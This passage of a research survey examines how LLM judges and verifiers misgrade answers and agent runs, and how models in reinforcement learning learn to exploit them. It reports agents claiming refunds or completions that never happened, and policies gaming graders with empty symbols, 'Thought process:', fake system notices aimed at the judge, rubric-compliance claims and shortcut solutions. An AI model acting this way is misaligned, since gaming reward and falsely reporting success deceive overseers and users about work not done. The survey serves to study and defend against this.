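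The first two rules can conflict. "Probably Paris, but it could be Lyon" expresses uncertainty and includes the correct answer, but it also gives two answers, so a judge following these instructions could accept or reject it. The numerical rule is also looser than it sounds if the judge takes it to allow rounding. The judge would then accept values from 3.135 to 3.145 for a reference of 3.14, a range of about 0.3%, and values from 4.5 to 5.5 for a reference of 5, a range of 20%.

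Lin and colleagues found 97.8% agreement between the judge and people on 1,000 responses. On the 70 science responses, where correctness was harder to define, agreement fell to 84.3%. They didn't measure the effect of individual rules, so the overall figure doesn't show whether the judge grades undecided responses correctly. If such responses are rare, even consistent mistakes on them would hardly lower the overall agreement.

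A model can raise its score by listing several answers if the grader accepts any response that mentions the correct option. On a four-option question, a model that guesses one option scores 25% on average, one that names two scores 50%, and one that names all four scores 100%. Some graders are nearly this lenient. For example, xFinder-Llama usually picked one option when a response argued for several.

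For partial answers, Gupta and Joshi cite measurements of judges that use a rubric, a list of criteria that a response can satisfy separately. Compared with a panel of stronger models, a weak judge wrongly accepted 10.3% and wrongly rejected 6.8% on medical rubrics, and 19.8% and 4.4% on science rubrics. The panel also consisted of language models, so these rates measure disagreement with stronger judges, not necessarily with experts.

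*Beyond Case Law* (2026) reports that an automatic grader of answers about Korean law often accepted generic answers that left out a required name, such as the Ministry of National Defense, whereas human graders marked them down. Yet the automatic grader leaned towards strictness overall, with a false negative rate of 10.80%, and tended to reject answers that were more specific than a short reference answer. A grader can therefore be lenient with vague answers and strict with detailed ones, which a single error rate would not show.

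LLM judges usually lean towards acceptance, and *SLMJury* (2026) found the same tendency in its three best small judges, which accepted an incorrect answer in about 60% to 65% of their errors. This share also depends on the test set, because a judge has more chances to accept wrong answers if most of the answers are wrong. On mathematics, these judges sometimes rejected correct solutions with unusual notation, an error typical of rule-based checkers.

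### Agents that report success

Grading is harder when a language model carries out a task instead of answering a question. Such a model, called an agent, uses software to do things like change a flight booking. The judge reads a record of the agent's actions and messages and decides whether it completed the task. Here, the equivalent of an empty solution is a closing message that confidently reports something that didn't happen.

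*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) describes an airline agent that tells a customer it has processed a $686 refund when the database contains no such refund. Advani calls this false success and looked for it in 9,876 records from tau2-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks that checks the final state of a database. Agents failed in 1,730 of the records and claimed success in 616 of those failures. They claimed success in 45% of failures on airline tasks and 47% on retail tasks, but only 3% on telecom tasks, where a simulated customer can check the result independently.

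Advani then tested whether five LLM judges could tell false successes from real ones. Advani varied the prompt, removed the closing message, gave the judges a checklist and showed them the benchmark's full specification of the task. No judge scored an AUROC above 0.65 in any condition, where 0.5 is chance. AUROC is the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. The judges rated records with phrases such as "successfully" or "has been processed" as more complete, whether or not the agent had done the work.

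A simple statistical classifier that counts words and word pairs scored 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen. It had the advantage of training on labelled examples from the same benchmark, while the judges received only instructions. Its score also involves some circularity, because Advani identified false successes partly by the words in the closing message. But the classifier performed almost as well when Advani hid the 30 most predictive words from it, so the circularity probably explains little of its lead.

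Advani also reports that the best judge scored 0.54 on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in personal apps, but this is much weaker evidence of leniency. That test compared false successes with failures that the agent had admitted. Both left the task incomplete, so a perfect judge of completion would give them the same verdict and score about 0.5.

The clearest evidence about the direction of the errors comes from *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which tested 27 judges on 1,019 records of agents using websites, phones and desktop computers. Three people labelled each record, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. The agents had completed the task in 43% of the records. The judges read the agent's written reasoning and actions along with the last five screenshots.

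The table gives results for some of the judges. The last column covers the failed runs in a subset of 284 difficult records, most of which the human annotators had disagreed on.

| Judge | Failed runs accepted | Successful runs rejected | Failed runs accepted, difficult subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11.1% | 8.9% | 30.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.2% | 8.2% | 32.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.8% | 19.1% | 35.4% |
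| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.7% | 2.5% | 54.5% |
| GPT-4o | 31.0% | 3.2% | 82.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 53.7% | 0.2% | 98.5% |

Across all judges, wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections by three to one, and about two thirds of all errors were acceptances of an incomplete task. For the strongest judges, the ratio was about two to one. The imbalance is partly because the test set contains more failures than successes. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 11.1% of failures and rejected 8.9% of successes, so its two error rates were fairly close. GPT-4o accepted nearly three times as large a share of failures as Claude Opus 4.8 did. A few judges, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, erred more toward strictness than leniency.

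Even the best judges still make many errors on the difficult subset. Claude Opus 4.8 judged 69.7% of its runs correctly, no better than a program that always answers "failed", because 70% of these runs had failed. Sun and colleagues selected deceptive records and a high share of failures, so these rates don't describe everyday agent work. They are more relevant to training, which can make records that mislead a judge more common.

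Sun and colleagues attribute the leniency to the judges' reliance on the agent's own account. Removing the text of the agent's reasoning and actions changed 22.7% of the verdicts and lowered accuracy by 7.2 percentage points on average. Removing only the reasoning lowered it by 1.8 points, and changing which screenshots the judge saw changed accuracy by less than half a point. These results show that the judges depend on the text, but not that the text misleads them, since accuracy fell without it. Advani's finding about confident phrases is more direct evidence that an agent's claims can mislead a judge.

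Combining judges also helped little here. A majority vote of the top three was about one point more accurate than the best single judge, at several times the cost. On 99% of the records, at least one judge in the full pool was right, but there is no way to tell which one from a vote.

Better instructions may help judges reject failed responses, but the evidence is weak. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, kept a 7B judge unchanged and repeatedly rewrote its grading criteria so that its verdicts would match the known outcomes of a set of agent runs. On new customer-service runs, the judge accepted 11.5% of the failures, compared with 17.3% under generic criteria. The researchers describe this as roughly half as often, but it is a reduction of one third. The difference comes from three runs, and the judge's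 overall agreement with the true outcomes didn't improve significantly.

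## When does a model in training learn to use a format shortcut?

Some LLM judges accept a lone colon as a correct answer. This harms training only if the policy sometimes answers with a colon, because each reward then makes that answer more likely. In one run, the policy ended up answering almost every question with "Thought Process:", which required both a judge that accepted the phrase and a policy that wrote it.

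### Sampled, accepted, reinforced

A format shortcut spreads through a feedback loop. The policy samples a response that happens to use the shortcut, and the grader accepts it. If the response's reward is above its group's average, the update makes that response more likely. At the next step, the policy uses the shortcut slightly more often and is rewarded for it more often. The loop can't start if the policy never samples the shortcut or the grader never accepts responses that use it. It also stalls if the grader accepts the other responses in the group just as often, because the shortcut's average advantage is then zero.

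Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine the first two conditions into one number. A pattern's exposure is how often the policy writes it, multiplied by how often the grader accepts it. Multiplying this by the number of responses per training step gives the number of rewards the pattern can expect per step. Suppose a policy writes 256 responses a step, 4% of them show the pattern, and the grader accepts 60% of those:

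256 × 0.04 × 0.60 ≈ 6.1 rewarded responses per step

A second pattern might fool the grader 90% of the time but appear in only 0.5% of responses, so it would earn about 1.2 rewards a step. Someone who audited only the grader would rank the second pattern as the worse flaw, but the first earns rewards five times as often.

### Fourteen patterns and seven judges

Lyu and colleagues tested whether exposure predicts what a model in training learns. They collected 14 kinds of response that contain no real answer, including a lone "{", random characters, "Thought process:", a bare claim that the answer is correct, and a fake system notice instructing the judge to approve. They submitted one example of each kind to seven judges on 471 math problems and recorded how often each judge accepted it.

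The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, hardly ever writes such responses, so the researchers planted them. They fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples with each pattern. They made three versions of the policy and rotated the percentages among them, so that every pattern appeared at every percentage, whatever its false positive rate. They then sampled 4,000 responses per version and difficulty level to measure how often the patterns came up, and recorded these exposure rates before training.

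The 36 main training runs each lasted 300 steps and used the judge's verdict as the only reward. A pattern counted as exploited when its share of wrong but accepted test responses rose by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive tests. This happened in 12 runs. In all 12, the first exploited pattern was the one with the highest exposure. It had the highest false positive rate in only 6 and was the policy's most frequent pattern in only 2.

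Exposure has a smaller advantage over the false positive rate in predicting which patterns a policy exploits at all. In the 24 runs with the four main judges, an exploited pattern had a higher exposure than an unexploited one 97.4% of the time. The figure for the false positive rate alone was 93.7%, so auditing the judge is still a good way to identify patterns that a policy might exploit. Exposure is more useful for predicting which of those patterns the policy will exploit first.

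The researchers tested this directly in six further runs. Each policy had learned only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. They chose pairs of patterns for which exposure and one of its two factors would give different predictions. The table shows one run for each pair.

| Judge | Pattern | Share of responses | Judge accepts | Rewards per step | Exploited first? |
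|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | claim that "advanced algorithms" confirm the answer | 2.1% | 61% | 3.3 | yes |
| | claim that theorems prove the answer | 0.6% | 90% | 1.4 | no |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "{" | 2.5% | 69% | 4.3 | yes |
| | "Thought process:" | 0.7% | 86% | 1.5 | no |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | claim that theorems prove the answer | 1.4% | 90% | 3.2 | yes |
| | fake system notice | 1.9% | 30% | 1.4 | no |

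In all six runs, exposure correctly predicted whether the model would learn the format shortcut. It predicted this better than the false positive rate did in the first two pairs of runs, and better than frequency did in the third.

Exposure also predicts roughly when exploitation begins. A fit to the 12 main runs gives

onset step ≈ 281 / (rewards per step)^1.03

so the pattern with 6.1 rewards a step would take hold at about step 43. In the six runs with two patterns, exploitation began somewhat earlier than this formula predicts, though always within the 90% range that the researchers had recorded in advance.

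### Why only hard problems

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, which the original model had solved in one or two of eight attempts. On easy problems, which it had solved in five to seven of eight, even patterns expected to earn 9.4 rewards per step didn't spread. The judges accepted 14.7% of the planted patterns at both levels of difficulty, so stricter judging on easy problems doesn't explain the difference.

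The difference comes from the way GRPO compares each response with its group. In a group of eight of which the judge accepts a share q, an accepted response has the advantage

A = √(7(1 − q) / (8q))

If a shortcut is the only accepted response in a group of eight, its advantage A is 2.5. If it is one of five accepted responses, A is only 0.7. Early in training, the more easily fooled judges accepted about a fifth of all responses to hard problems and about two thirds of those to easy ones, so an accepted shortcut pushed the policy about 2.6 times as strongly on hard problems as on easy ones.

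Rejected attempts matter too. Averaged over acceptances and rejections, a pattern's advantage is proportional to

(false positive rate − q) / √(q(1 − q))

With a false positive rate of 60%, this is +0.96 when the judge accepts 21% of responses and −0.08 when it accepts 64%. The same pattern becomes more common on hard problems and slowly less common on easy ones, because honest attempts at easy problems earn more reward. Lyu and colleagues multiplied this quantity by the pattern's frequency. The resulting score separated exploited from unexploited patterns better than exposure did (99.3% against 97.4%), mainly because it gives lower scores to patterns on easy problems.

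The hard and easy problems came from two collections in different proportions, so they differed in more than difficulty. But the gap in acceptance rates remained when the researchers looked at one collection alone.

### What happens without planted patterns

Planting the patterns shows which one spreads, but not how often a policy would start writing them unprompted. Of 174,760 responses from the original 1.5B policy, only 19 fitted any of the 14 patterns. Even a judge that accepted all of them would have granted fewer than 0.03 rewards a step, and no pattern in the main runs spread with fewer than 1.92 rewards a step. Three control runs without planted patterns used the most easily fooled judge, and none showed exploitation within 300 steps. The experiment also covers only one small policy, problems with whole-number answers and patterns that the researchers already knew. In the main runs,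 planted examples made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning data, far more than anyone would expect by accident.

However, policies also find such patterns without being taught them, as the 7B policy did in the "Thought Process:" run. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment by Li and colleagues in which 5 of 10 runs that differed only in their random seed collapsed, mostly into empty responses. The policy had settled on these within about 170 steps. Whether a policy finds the pattern early enough can therefore depend on chance.

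Fine-tuning data can also introduce a shortcut by accident. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which 1.2% of the fine-tuning examples showed cheating on coding tests. Two of the six models began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning.

### Rules, generative judges and discriminative judges

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B without planting any shortcut. One run used only a rule-based checker, and the others also used a judge whenever the checker rejected an answer. Most of the judges were generative, meaning they write out some reasoning before the verdict. One, xVerify, is discriminative and outputs only the verdict.

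To detect exploitation, the researchers had GPT-4o grade the policy's responses to 1,000 training questions at regular intervals. If the training reward rises but GPT-4o's grades don't, the policy is probably exploiting the training grader. The table gives each run's best score on the AIME 2024 problems, where the policy scored 0.3 before training.

| Judge consulted after the rules | Type | AIME 2024 | Training reward compared with GPT-4o's grades |
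|---|---|---|---|
| none | rules only | 15.3 | stayed close |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | generative | 20.4 | stayed close |
| the same model, fine-tuned for grading | generative | 17.8 | separated at about iteration 450 |
| xVerify-3B | discriminative | 21.7 | stayed within 0.004 |

The rules limited the policy's improvement by rejecting correct answers. Adding the ordinary generative judge raised the average over six benchmarks from 55.0 to 57.3. With the fine-tuned judge, the average peaked at 55.6. The training reward then jumped at about iteration 450, and GPT-4o's grades later fell steeply. The policy had begun to answer with single symbols such as "{" or with long gibberish. Applying the rules first did not prevent this, because the rules reject such answers and the judge then grades them.

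The same judge failed on two other sets of training questions. On harder mathematics, the reward diverged from GPT-4o's grades at step 400, and the run's best average was 55.5, compared with 58.7 for rules alone. On general science, the reward diverged after about 200 steps, and the policy's score on a science benchmark fell from 36.4 before training to 35.9.

The policy exploited the fine-tuned judge, even though it was more accurate than the original. On answers that the rules had rejected, fine-tuning raised the judge's precision (the share of its acceptances that were right) from 0.68 to 0.73, and the share of correct answers it accepted from 0.49 to 0.62. But fine-tuning also made the judge easier to fool with most of the tested tricks. Empty symbols, for example, succeeded 29.5% of the time instead of 23.6%. Gibberish succeeded about half as often, 10.6% instead of 20.8%, but the policy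 still learned to write it. A low false positive rate for a pattern in an audit therefore doesn't guarantee that a policy won't learn to use it.

Huang and colleagues suspected that their policy was too weak to exploit the original judge's flaws. Lyu and colleagues tested the same original and fine-tuned judges with identical starting policies and found a more specific explanation. The fine-tuned judge accepted "{" on 63% of problems and the original on 13%, although the fine-tuned one was more accurate on ordinary responses (0.979 against 0.933). On hard problems, the policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one, which was the only run with the original judge where a pattern's exposure was high enough.

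Huang and colleagues advise using rules alone where they rarely accept wrong answers or reject correct ones, and adding a judge, preferably a discriminative one, where the rules reject too many correct answers. The evidence for preferring a discriminative judge is one training run and audits in which one such judge, xVerify, accepted at most 1.1% of the main tricks. The researchers suggest that a judge that writes no reasoning produces less text that a trick can influence. But xVerify was also trained differently, so the experiment doesn't show whether the lack of reasoning protects it. In the runs by Lyu and colleagues, a smaller xVerify model also resisted exploitation during training, even by policies that already wrote the patterns.

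### A word that always earns the reward

Real judges have many flaws at once, so it is hard to tell which flaw caused which effect. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by starting with a perfect checker and adding one known error at a time. The task was to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The table shows how often a single attempt was correct after 500 training steps.

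| Error added to the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| none | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| rejects a random half of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| rejects correct answers if the response contains the LaTeX marker `\[` | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| accepts answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
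| accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Accepting half of all wrong answers at random lowered scores by only a few points, but accepting any response that contained a particular word destroyed the skill. A policy can also learn to avoid a trigger. When the checker rejected responses containing `\[`, Qwen and OLMo both stopped writing the marker and then learned the arithmetic. When it rejected every response in English, Qwen switched to Chinese and learned with some delay. OLMo filled its responses with repeated English words, which confused the program that identified the language.

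"Certainly" and "python" had such different effects because of the text that came with them. A policy that opens with "Certainly!" can still solve the problem, and it often did, but once every response earned the reward, training provided little signal for improvement. The word "python" led the policy to write computer code that it couldn't run and to invent the result. For the sum above, whose answer is 79.637, it gave −33.054. The policy rarely found the correct answer even with repeated attempts. Before training, Qwen had solved 86.2% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts, and afterwards it solved 4.0%.

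Egashira and colleagues measure this with a phrase's conditional advantage, which is the average advantage of the responses that contain the phrase, calculated with the perfect checker. A positive value means responses with the phrase are more often correct than the others in their group. They then train a separate policy for each of about 60 three-word phrases, using a checker that accepts any response containing the phrase. Four of the results show the pattern.

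| Phrase | Share of responses before training | Conditional advantage | True accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

Rewarding phrases that accompany good work made the policy stop improving early. Rewarding "reason step by", a common phrase that accompanies bad work, made the policy repeat its instructions over and over and never give an answer. The rarer phrase "let me verify" disappeared during training and did almost no harm.

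This last case shows that exposure isn't enough to predict exploitation. The checker accepted every response with "let me verify", so the phrase would have earned about 15 rewards a step at first, far more than the 1.92 at which patterns took hold for Lyu and colleagues. The phrase probably didn't take hold because the policy could learn to do these sums. Correct work earned the same reward, was more common from the start and probably spread before the phrase could. A shortcut has less competition from correct work on problems that the policy rarely solves.

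A model is also less likely to learn the shortcut when the trigger is less reliable. When the checker accepted "python" responses only 80% of the time, training was slow but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the policy stopped exploiting the word and learned almost normally. An instruction-tuned policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, never wrote "python" in training, so the checker's flaw had no effect on it.

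### A format reward at its maximum

A policy can also earn reward for format without the grader making a mistake, when the developer chooses to reward format separately. The PyTorch grader described earlier gives 0.1 for a wrong answer between the expected tags. This small reward is meant to teach the policy the format before it can solve the problems.

Suppose a policy gets all eight responses to a hard problem wrong but uses the tags in three, which each earn a format reward of 0.1. Those three have an advantage of +1.2. The advantage would be the same if the reward were 1.0, because GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within the group. A small format reward therefore has as much effect as a large one as long as no answer is correct. The policy soon uses the tags every time. All eight responses then earn 0.1, every advantage is zero, and learning stops with the format reward at its maximum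 and accuracy still at zero.

Learning the format this way is milder than exploiting a judge, since the policy has learned what the developer chose to reward. If one response is later correct, it earns 1.0 while the others earn 0.1, and learning resumes. Rewarding responses only for containing a boxed answer even raised one Qwen model's test scores. The total reward rises as the policy learns the tags, and the main danger is mistaking this for progress in mathematics. Verma recommends checking the separate parts of the reward whenever the total rises while test results fall. If the reward is stuck at zero, the first things to examine are the extractor, the format reward and the differences within groups.

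### Claiming to meet the rubric

Judges often score answers to open-ended questions against a rubric, and a response can earn credit by stating that it meets the criteria. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found this in a model trained on science questions. The model first learned to imitate answers from a larger model that had seen the rubric, then continued training through reinforcement learning with Qwen3-32B as the judge.

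One question asked for a derivation in statistical physics. One model's response said that it contained the derivation, was at least 7,000 words long and met the rubric criteria. It contained no derivation, but the judge gave it full marks. Another model's response, which included actual formulas, scored 0.648.

After 600 steps, a keyword search flagged such claims in 75.2% of the model's responses. The researchers had the same judge regrade these responses with instructions to quote supporting text and give no credit for claims alone. The model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. The inflated scores also weakened training. For 41.2% of the questions, all eight responses had received full marks, so the rubric score could no longer distinguish between them.

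In a separate run, the model learned to write outlines instead of answers. When asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmentation, it listed points that an answer should discuss, and the judge gave it 30 out of 30. By step 896, a search for such lists flagged 42.6% of responses, and regrading lowered the average score from 0.677 to 0.362.

How a model is prepared before reinforcement learning seems to matter. Wang and colleagues prepared a second model by having the larger model guide each word of the second model's own responses. The search flagged only 1.7% of that model's responses at step 600, and its score hardly changed. The researchers suggest that the larger model's complete answers, written to score highly, already contained some claims of compliance, which the first model copied and the judge then rewarded. If so, the preparation planted the pattern by accident. They didn't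 test this directly, and the larger model had been instructed not to mention the rubric. The problem also varied between models. In the main comparison, GPT-4o-mini applied a similar strict prompt to every response, and the 7B models from the two methods scored 0.815 and 0.829.

### Blocking one pattern

Blocking a known pattern by rule is the obvious fix, but it can lead the policy to exploit a different one. Lyu and colleagues repeated four of their runs with one pattern blocked. In two of them, they blocked the pattern the policy had exploited in the original run, and it exploited another only 10 and 20 steps later than before. In the other two, they blocked the pattern with the highest false positive rate, and the policy exploited the same pattern as in the original run. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploited pattern in three of the four repeated runs, while the false positive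 rate predicted it in none.

A second pattern can also take over without any repair. In the run where "{" spread first, at step 40, "Thought process:" followed at step 50 and had replaced it by step 300. Once "{" filled most of the groups, the average acceptance rate approached 69%, the rate at which the judge accepted "{". The judge accepted "Thought process:" 86% of the time, so it earned more reward than average and kept spreading. Exposure decides which pattern spreads first, but another pattern can replace it if its false positive rate is higher. A developer who looks only at the final responses would then be wrong about which pattern spread first.

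Making a checker stricter can backfire. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of a checker that accepted nearly correct answers, so that it allowed errors in only one direction. It accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but training went worse, especially for OLMo, probably because the reward pushed the policy towards answers that were consistently too high or too low.

Retraining the judge has worked better. Gupta and Joshi report that Li and colleagues fine-tuned their judge on strings that had fooled it. The average number of false positives per training run fell from 655 to 42, and all eight collapses across two sets of problems no longer occurred. A new search still found strings that the retrained judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time. Whether those strings matter depends on how often a model in training would write them.

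Another option is to use a trusted grader for some training steps. Egashira and colleagues switched to the perfect checker once every 10 steps, which was enough for policies that would otherwise have stopped improving. With "python" as the trigger, they needed it every second step to prevent collapse. In most cases the policy kept writing the trigger in nearly every response but learned to put correct work next to it.

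## Can a correct final answer still be a shortcut?

A response can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. In an example from *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026), a reader is on page 90 of a 210-page book and was on page 60 an hour ago. The model works out that 120 pages remain, then calculates that she read 60 − 90 = −30 pages in the last hour. It drops the minus sign without comment, divides 120 by 30 and correctly answers 4 hours.

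A grader should accept this response if the score is supposed to measure only whether the final answer is correct, however the model found it. If the score is supposed to measure valid reasoning, the response is a false positive, as Gupta and Joshi point out, and a grader that checks only the answer is too lenient. The difference may not matter to someone who just needs the number, but people usually read benchmark scores as evidence of an ability that carries over to new problems, where the same luck or trick may not work.

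### What makes a method a shortcut

In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) call a solution a hack if its answer is correct but a shortcut replaces the reasoning that the problem was meant to test. The shortcut must replace an essential step, avoid the tested skill altogether and leave the answer without independent support, so a solution isn't a hack just because its method differs from the reference solution. Typical shortcuts are numerical search, extending a pattern from a few cases, and recalling an answer and checking it against one condition.

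Testing candidate answers can be sound in one solution and a shortcut in another. In two chemistry examples, a model identifies a metal salt this way. One solution first derives an equation from the data, then tries iron and uses the equation to rule out the alternatives. The other recalls thallium sulfate and checks only that thallium makes up 81% of its mass. It never calculates the figures for thallium carbonate (87%) or thallium nitrate (77%), so it gives no reason to reject them.

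### Harder problems, more shortcuts

Ren and colleagues collected 3,528 solutions by eleven models to Olympiad-level competition problems and to questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a benchmark of very hard questions. The problems covered mathematics, physics and chemistry. A panel of LLM judges read each solution without seeing the reference answer and decided whether it took a shortcut. The panel flagged 28.3% of the solutions to Olympiad-level problems and 37.4% of those to HLE questions, compared with 2.2% of a separate set of 603 solutions to common textbook problems.

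These percentages include solutions with wrong answers, so they measure how often models take shortcuts, not how much of their score comes from shortcuts. Part of the rise also occurs because only strong models answered the textbook problems, while the eleven models included some much weaker ones. With only the strongest current version of each model family, the shares are 2.2%, 16.1% and 26.3%.

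The table shows how much the shortcuts contribute to the scores of some of the models.

| Model | Accuracy | Share of correct answers flagged | Correct and not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 38.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 8.2% | 40.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 21.2% | 33.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 23.7% | 26.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% | 5.7% |

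GPT-5.5 has the highest accuracy but falls to third place if flagged answers don't count. Gemini's low share of flagged answers may be partly due to the judging procedure. Gemini was one of the three judges, and no model judged its own solutions, so the panel flagged a Gemini solution only if both other judges agreed. For models outside the panel, two of three votes were enough.

### How far experts validated the judges

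To check the panel, 21 experts with PhDs labelled 300 solutions by three of the models. Each solution was labelled by only one expert, who later reviewed their own labels, so the study can't show how often two experts would agree on what counts as a shortcut.

The panel agreed with the experts 75.4% of the time, but a program that never flagged a shortcut would have agreed with them 64.8% of the time, because the experts found no shortcut in that share of the solutions. The panel did much better than such a program in mathematics (79.6% against 54.1%) but slightly worse in chemistry (64.9% against 67.0%), so the chemistry results deserve little weight.

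The panel missed 40 of the 103 shortcuts that the experts found and wrongly flagged 32 of 190 sound solutions. Ren and colleagues conclude that their figures are lower bounds. With these error rates, however, the panel would undercount shortcuts only if they made up more than about 30% of solutions, and would overcount them below that level. The rates may not apply to the whole collection, because the researchers deliberately included many suspicious solutions in the sample. A correction for this sampling, based on an earlier single judge, raised the estimates in all three subjects. The true overall share of shortcuts could well be higher than reported, but that isn't established for each model.

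### When is searching a legitimate method?

One objection is that numerical search can be good mathematics, as the main example in *Right Answer, Wrong Method* illustrates. The problem asks for the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, tested nearby numbers for primality, and multiplied sequences of primes until one gave the right product.

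Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because it replaces the intended derivation and checks only that the primes have the right product. But that check proves the answer, because a whole number has only one prime factorisation and so no other six primes could be correct. The sixth root also gives a good reason to search where the model did. Unless the problem forbade searching, it is hard to see what the solution lacks, especially since the researchers' own rules allow testing candidates when that is an accepted method and the check is conclusive.

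Another of their examples fits the definition better. A model asked to derive the shape of a hanging elastic rope got stuck, wrote that it had seen the result before, and added a two-line justification. The answer was right, but the solution didn't prove it.

MathArena, a platform that tests models on mathematics, uses a more permissive rule. The prompt for its proof judge, published in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), gives a different but valid method the same credit and allows any tool the problem doesn't forbid. This also reduces the need to guess what a problem was meant to test. LLM judges disagree about what counts as a shortcut. When three audited the same 300 solutions, GPT-5.2 flagged 46.4%, while Gemini and Claude each flagged about 26%.

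### Telling models not to take shortcuts

Ren and colleagues also tested whether instructions could discourage shortcuts. Three models answered hard problems under a standard prompt and under four stricter ones, which let a model decline if it couldn't solve the problem rigorously. The table shows the standard prompt, the mildest alternative and the strictest.

| Prompt | Accuracy | All solutions flagged | Correct and not flagged | Declined |
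|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 41.5% | 22.3% | 34.7% | 0.0% |
| Allows search where it is the intended method | 39.8% | 12.6% | 35.1% | 13.1% |
| Requires the model to commit to a method first | 33.3% | 6.9% | 31.3% | 22.5% |

The researchers conclude that much of the lost accuracy had come from shortcuts, because the models mostly declined to answer instead of finding sound derivations. This is only partly true of the strictest prompt, because 3.4 of the 8.2 points of accuracy lost were answers that the panel would have considered sound. The mildest prompt lowered accuracy by 1.7 points and left the share of sound answers almost unchanged.

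The instructions and the judges' criteria came from the same expert labels, so a model could lower its flag rate by presenting a recalled formula as a derivation, without reasoning any better. The option to decline was meant to reduce this incentive.

### Answers that are easy to guess

Guessing and searching work best when there are few possible answers or when a candidate is easy to check. Ren and colleagues found shortcuts in 42% of solutions to HLE mathematics questions but only 16% on PHYBench, a physics benchmark that is also very hard. They suggest that whole numbers are easier to search for than formulas, but don't claim to have shown that this causes the difference.

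*Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (Wang, Basu and colleagues, 2026) measured how common guessable answers are in about 7,400 MATH training problems. It classed 55.95% of the answers as bounded, meaning that their form allows only a limited number of possible values.

| Form of answer | Share of problems | Chance that a random guess is right |
|---|---|---|
| Whole number from −10 to 10 | 24.4% | 4.8% |
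| Other whole number from −100 to 100 | 23.0% | 0.5% |
| Simple fraction | 7.5% | 1.0% |
| Member of a small listed set | 0.6% | 20.0% |
| Percentage | 0.4% | 1.0% |

The 55.95% figure overstates the problem for blind guessing. Even someone who knew the form of every answer would guess only about 1.5% of the whole set correctly. A model that can narrow down the candidates would do better.

Multiple choice gives guessing much more room. If a model reasons its way to the right answer with probability p and otherwise picks one of k options at random, its accuracy is

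p + (1 − p)/k

With p = 0.2 and four options, the accuracy is 40%, and half of the correct answers are guesses.

Training on final answers rewards a lucky guess as much as a correct derivation, and GRPO reinforces both most strongly when few responses in the group are correct. But on four-option questions, three out of four guesses are wrong, and training suppresses the wrong ones. Guessing should therefore replace attempts to solve the problem only where those attempts succeed less than 25% of the time.

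Wang and colleagues gave every correct response the same advantage, regardless of how many others in its group were correct. A small Qwen model trained this way averaged 43.1% on four benchmarks that they class as bounded-answer, compared with 38.5% under GRPO. On four open-answer benchmarks, the averages were almost equal. This fits their explanation that lucky guesses held GRPO back, but the improvement is weak evidence for it, because DAPO, which still compares rewards within each group, reached 42.8% on the bounded-answer benchmarks.

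### Listing labels instead of finding a rule

In some tasks, a model can pass by copying information from the question. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studies inductive logic tasks, in which a model has to find a general rule that explains some examples. The question describes several trains and labels each one eastbound or westbound. A proper answer might be "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". A simple checker tests only whether the answer gives every train in the question the right label, so a model can pass by listing the labels, as in "train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is eastbound".

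To detect this, the researchers renamed all the trains and cars and retested the same answer. A rule about red cars still works, but a list of the old names fails. The table shows the results on the 250 hardest tasks. The last column, the sum of the two before it, is the score from a checker that tests only the labels.

| Model | Found a rule | Passed only before renaming | Score from the simple checker |
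|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 0.4% | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 44% | 23.6% | 68% |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 73.6% | 77% |

The simple checker would reverse the ranking and put the model that found the fewest rules first. More reasoning can also make the problem worse. GPT-5 mini never took this shortcut at low effort. Some answers were lists disguised as rules, such as defining an eastbound train as one that contains any of several named cars.

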